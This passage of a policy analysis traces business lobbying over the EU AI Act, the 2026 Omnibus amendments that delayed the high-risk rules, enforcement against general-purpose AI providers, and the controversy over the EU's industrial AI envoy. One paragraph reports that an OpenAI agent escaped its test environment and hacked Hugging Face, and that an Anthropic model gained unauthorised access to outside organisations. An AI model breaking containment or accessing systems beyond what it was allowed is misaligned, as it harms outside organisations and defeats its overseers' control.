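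ERT companies still have an interest in what providers do. If Philips, for example, built medical software on another company's model, it could be responsible for a high-risk system and would need to know what the model can do and where it fails. The Code's transparency form is meant to supply this kind of information, though providers would rather disclose less. ERT companies would also lose if, as Weber feared, providers kept new models out of Europe.

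For most of them, then, the high-risk rules were the larger concern, and on those the Commission had left its decision open.

### What began in August 2025, and enforcement since

On 2 August 2025 the GPAI duties began to apply to new models. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's general fines, of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, took effect the same day but did not yet apply to GPAI providers (Technology's Legal Edge, *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect*, 2025).

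The Commission's other powers over GPAI providers also did not take effect until August 2026. Until then it could not compel a provider to hand over documents, give it access to a model for testing or correct a fault. Providers of the most advanced models still had to notify the Commission of them, and the AI Office held technical talks with providers about their handling of risk. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes supervision during this period as very cooperative. It calls the end of the period "the end of the grace period", although Regnier had said there would be no grace period.

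The powers took effect on schedule. The AI Office can now fine a GPAI provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It has also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report the model's provider, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). ERT companies can use this channel to complain if a supplier withholds documentation.

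The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Virkkunen said the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented model theft, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

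The AI Office sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents that summer, although both companies had signed the Code in full. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

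Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that it is uncertain whether the Act covers such incidents. The GPAI duties apply to models placed on the EU market, and a model that escapes during testing may not be on the market yet. Regnier nonetheless said in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). "Fully" was an exaggeration, since the high-risk rules had not begun to apply.

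By early December 2026 the Commission was preparing its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic. It could open them that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

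## September 2025 to December 2026: the ERT asks for a delay and the Act is amended

On 15 September 2025, a delegation of 21 ERT members met von der Leyen in Brussels. Three had signed the July letter (Faury of Airbus, Jakobs of Philips and Pouyanné of TotalEnergies), and four others had signed the 2023 open letter. The ERT's *Europe’s business leaders meet President von der Leyen* (2025) lists eight subjects of discussion, from the single market to energy. On digital policy, the ERT called simpler rules "paramount" and said it looked forward to the Commission's "digital omnibus", a planned package of amendments to the EU's technology laws. It did not name the AI Act or ask for a delay.

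Mario Draghi, the ERT's guest in Rome that May, did both the next day. According to Kroet and Genovese's *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*, he called the Act "a source of uncertainty" and wanted to pause its high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks". He had little complaint about the rules already in force, saying that the first bans had caused no major complications and that the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what. His request was narrower than the July letter's, which also covered GPAI models. But he set no end date, and it is harder to check whether the drawbacks are better understood than whether a standard has been published.

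The ERT did not publicly take up his call at its London plenary on 17 November. In its statement, the ERT (2025) asked for faster simplification and the "revision of legislation hampering the application of advanced technologies". The AI Act and the Data Act are both obvious candidates, but the ERT named neither.

Two days later the Commission published the AI Omnibus, its proposal to amend the AI Act. In July its spokesperson had said there would be no pause, but the Commission now proposed to postpone the high-risk duties until the standards were available. Companies with Annex III systems would then have had six months to comply.

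### The ERT's request of March 2026

The ERT asked for a delay in its own name in March 2026, in an expert paper on the Digital Omnibus. It appears to be the ERT's earliest public request to postpone duties already in the Act. (Its 2023 request for a transition of at least 36 months concerned a law still under negotiation.) ERT (2026) called the Commission's proposed delay "a constructive step" but wanted more, and made two requests about timing:

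- a 24-month postponement of "the remaining provisions of the AI Act"
- harmonised standards for high-risk systems at least 12 months before the duties apply

The ERT did not explain how its two requests fit together. If the standards had come out in December 2026, the second request alone would have let the Annex III duties begin in December 2027, eight months earlier than under the first. Presumably the ERT wanted both conditions met.

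The ERT gave a different reason for each period. The 12 months were for preparation, and the ERT argued that the Commission's six months were too few. It had made the same argument in 2023, and the late standards had since strengthened it. The 24 months were for a "comprehensive review" of the Act that should lead to a "revised European AI framework", which went beyond giving companies time to prepare. The civil society groups that opposed a pause in July 2025 had predicted that it would become an opportunity to rewrite the law, and the ERT was now openly asking for a pause for that purpose.

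The GPAI duties had already applied for seven months, so "remaining provisions" cannot have included them. But read literally, the phrase covers more than the high-risk rules, because the duty to mark AI-generated content and the Commission's power to fine GPAI providers were both due to start in August 2026. The ERT did not say whether it wanted to delay those too.

Its other requests on AI were more technical. It asked for European standards that match international ones and for guidance on which parts of a product count as "safety components". It also proposed a central EU register of GPAI models that comply with the Act, so that companies building on a model would not each have to assess it again.

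The paper gives more space to data than to AI. The ERT wanted companies to decide whether to share data with other businesses, and asked for a Data Act transition period of 36 months instead of 12. The heads of Siemens and SAP had named the same priority in their joint interview the previous July.

### A separate law on the dates

On 12 March the ERT and 47 other organisations wrote to Parliament and the Council. Most were trade associations, including ACEA for carmakers, MedTech Europe for medical technology and the German industry federation BDI. They asked both institutions to request a "standalone proposal" from the Commission that would only postpone the deadlines, as the EU had done for its sustainability rules.

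DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) had set out the reasoning a month earlier. The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August, so lawmakers had to finish the whole Omnibus by then. DIGITALEUROPE argued that this "artificial time pressure" was distorting the debate and that a separate delay would let lawmakers examine properly whether the Act worked. That is a fair point about lawmaking, but the deadline also limited how much of the Act anyone could reopen, and industry would have bargained more comfortably with the delay already secured.

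The signatories' main request about the Act's content in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) was to move sectors that already had product safety rules from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the Act's list of product safety laws. For products under the laws in Section A, such as medical devices and machinery, manufacturers must follow the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well as the product law. For products in Section B, most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and the EU writes matching requirements into the product laws instead. The signatories said that without the move, manufacturers faced two or three layers of overlapping documents and assessments.

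They supported this with two estimates of what a high-risk system costs a small or medium-sized company. The Commission's analysis gives up to €319,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. The higher estimate, €600,000, comes from a study published by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. General Catalyst also led the initiative behind the July letter, so that estimate is not independent of the campaign.

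The Commission did not split the proposal. On 26 March Parliament adopted its amendments with the dates and the other changes still in one text.

### The amended Act

Parliament and the Council had expected to agree in late April but were still divided over Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Parliament voted on the law on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council adopted it on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). The law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

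Parliament and the Council set fixed start dates for the high-risk rules instead of tying them to the standards. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Recital 40 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) limits this postponement to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which cover classification, requirements and the duties of companies. Providers with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 also received a short extension, until 2 December 2026, to comply with the rules on marking AI-generated content.

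A fixed date is easier to plan for, but it does not guarantee the 12 months with finished standards that the ERT wanted. Companies with Annex III systems would have 12 months if the full set of standards came out in December 2026, the earliest date DIGITALEUROPE had cited, and less if the standards were delayed again.

The delay benefits manufacturers even after it ends. Under recital 39, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A maker of scanners therefore has an extra year to launch models that will be exempt.

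Machinery is the only sector that moved from Section A to Section B. It is exempt from most of the AI Act but not from its safety requirements, although several summaries describe it as exempt. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards exist under that regulation, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

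Medical devices, toys and lifts stayed in Section A. The Commission can exempt them from particular AI Act requirements where the product law already gives equal protection. Philips, a medical equipment maker whose chief executive had signed the July letter, may therefore be exempted from some requirements, depending on later decisions. Siemens, which had not signed, gained more from the change for machinery because it has a large industrial automation business.

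Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which no longer includes software used only for convenience or to improve a product's performance. The ERT had asked only for guidance on the definition. Lawmakers weakened the duty to train staff, which had applied since February 2025. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, but they must take measures to support their learning. Lawmakers also simplified the registration of systems exempted from the high-risk category, though DIGITALEUROPE had wanted to abolish the register.

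One amendment tightened the Act by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Council's press release on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, says the ban would take effect in December 2026.

### What companies asked for and what they got

The table counts the ERT's 24 months from the original dates, which is the most natural reading of its paper.

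| | GPAI duties | Annex III high-risk systems | High-risk systems in products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original start | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| July 2025 letter | 24 months later: August 2027 | 24 months later: August 2028 | 24 months later: August 2029 |
| ERT, March 2026 | No delay sought; duties already applied | 24 months later: August 2028, with standards 12 months ahead | 24 months later: August 2029, with standards 12 months ahead |
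| Law of 2026 | No change | 16 months later: 2 December 2027 | 12 months later: 2 August 2028 |

The signatories of the July letter got two thirds of the delay they wanted for Annex III systems, half for regulated products and none for GPAI models. The ERT got the same postponement, but it did not get the two-year review or the guaranteed year to work with the standards that it had wanted.

### Why the EU delayed the rules

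In the preamble, Parliament and Council justified the new dates by saying that the standards, guidance and national supervisory authorities were not ready on time. Legislators use a preamble to defend their law, so it is not a neutral account, but this explanation fits the facts well. The amendment postpones the duties that depended on the standards, but not the GPAI duties. Virkkunen had also linked a possible delay to the standards before the July letter was published.

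The late standards made some kind of relief likely, but not necessarily a 16-month delay. The Commission could have relied on interim guidance or written common specifications, and Zenner and Hallensleben had thought a few extra months might be enough. Lobbying probably affected the length of the delay. By the time the Commission made its proposal, DIGITALEUROPE, BusinessEurope, the July signatories and several governments had all asked for a longer postponement, and Draghi had made the idea respectable in a way that a trade association could not. Their individual effects are hard to separate. The ERT's own request came about four months after the Commission's proposal, so it cannot have been a cause. At most, it helped keep the delay in the text during the negotiations, when few people in Brussels were still arguing for August 2026.

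The argument that lobbying influenced the amendments is stronger for the changes in content than for the delay. Late standards did not require lawmakers to move machinery into Section B, and industry had explicitly asked for that move.

German pressure plausibly contributed. In June 2025, Stieffatre found the idea of a pause gaining ground in Germany, among other countries. In *Digital Fitness Check*, its paper on the EU's digital laws, the BDI asked for a separate 24-month delay of the high-risk rules. Stan (2026) wrote in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* that Siemens had "helped roll back the AI Act". But the French federation of mechanical industries and the European machine tool makers also signed the joint statement of March 2026, and Poland, the Czech Republic and Sweden had all wanted a delay in 2025. Germany's influence explains the treatment of machinery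 better than it explains the dates.

American pressure is the weakest explanation for the delay. In the weeks before Draghi's speech, Donald Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries whose laws target American technology companies. The Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate its own territory. The threat may have made officials more cautious in general. But a delay designed to please Washington would have started with the GPAI duties, which were the American companies' main grievance. Those duties began on time, and the Commission's power to enforce them followed on schedule in August 2026.

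### The Siemens chairman as EU envoy

According to Bertuzzi (2026), von der Leyen raised the idea of an EU envoy for AI at an ERT meeting in Gothenburg in May 2026. On 3 June, less than four weeks after the provisional agreement on the Omnibus, the Commission gave the post to Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens. Snabe had signed the 2023 open letter, was an ERT member in 2025 and belonged to the delegation that met von der Leyen that September. These meetings show how easily the ERT's members can reach the Commission's president, but not that the ERT proposed Snabe or the post.

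The post is unpaid and runs until 31 March 2027. Snabe agreed to suspend his membership of the advisory boards of Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai but remained chairman of Siemens. Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament, led by Brando Benifei, asked the Commission to publish his mandate, his declaration of interests and its assessment of possible conflicts. They also asked what would prevent one company from gaining privileged access (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*).

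The Commission did not regard his role at Siemens as a conflict of interest. Regnier said the Commission was "fully behind the AI Act" and that the new adviser was "there for the other side", meaning innovation. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) noted that another spokesperson promised "robust safeguards" without giving details.

Regnier's distinction is hard to maintain. According to the European Commission's press release, *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, Snabe's role includes helping to ensure "coherence between technological innovation and the EU's legislative framework". An adviser with that task can hardly avoid the AI Act, and his company had an obvious interest in how the Commission would write the new machinery requirements.

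On 10 June four campaign groups asked the Commission to cancel the appointment. The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026) argues that no safeguard could remove the conflict of interest. The groups objected to Snabe's ties to Siemens and to his seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power for data centres, and Temasek, which invests in digital companies. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) reports that one of the groups, Corporate Europe Observatory, also said he owned millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies.

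The Commission had still not replied three months later, and on 10 September the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry. Its immediate subject was the unanswered letter, though campaigners welcomed it as an inquiry into Snabe's appointment. The Ombudsman asked the Commission to reply, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026), and did not find that Snabe had a conflict of interest.

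Snabe presented his recommendations on 30 November 2026, four months ahead of schedule, because he thought AI was advancing too fast to wait. B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026) reported that he gave Europe 12 to 18 months to gain momentum in industrial AI. Most of his ten initiatives are about building and using AI. For example, he wants Europe to raise its share of the world's AI computing power from under 5% to 15% by 2030 and to use AI more in preventive healthcare and farming.

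But he also named four conditions for faster progress, which EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) lists as "simplified rules", more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing. The ERT's March paper also called for simpler rules and some official confirmation that a model complies. Both requests are common across European industry, so the overlap is weak evidence that the ERT influenced him. The Commission said it would review the recommendations.
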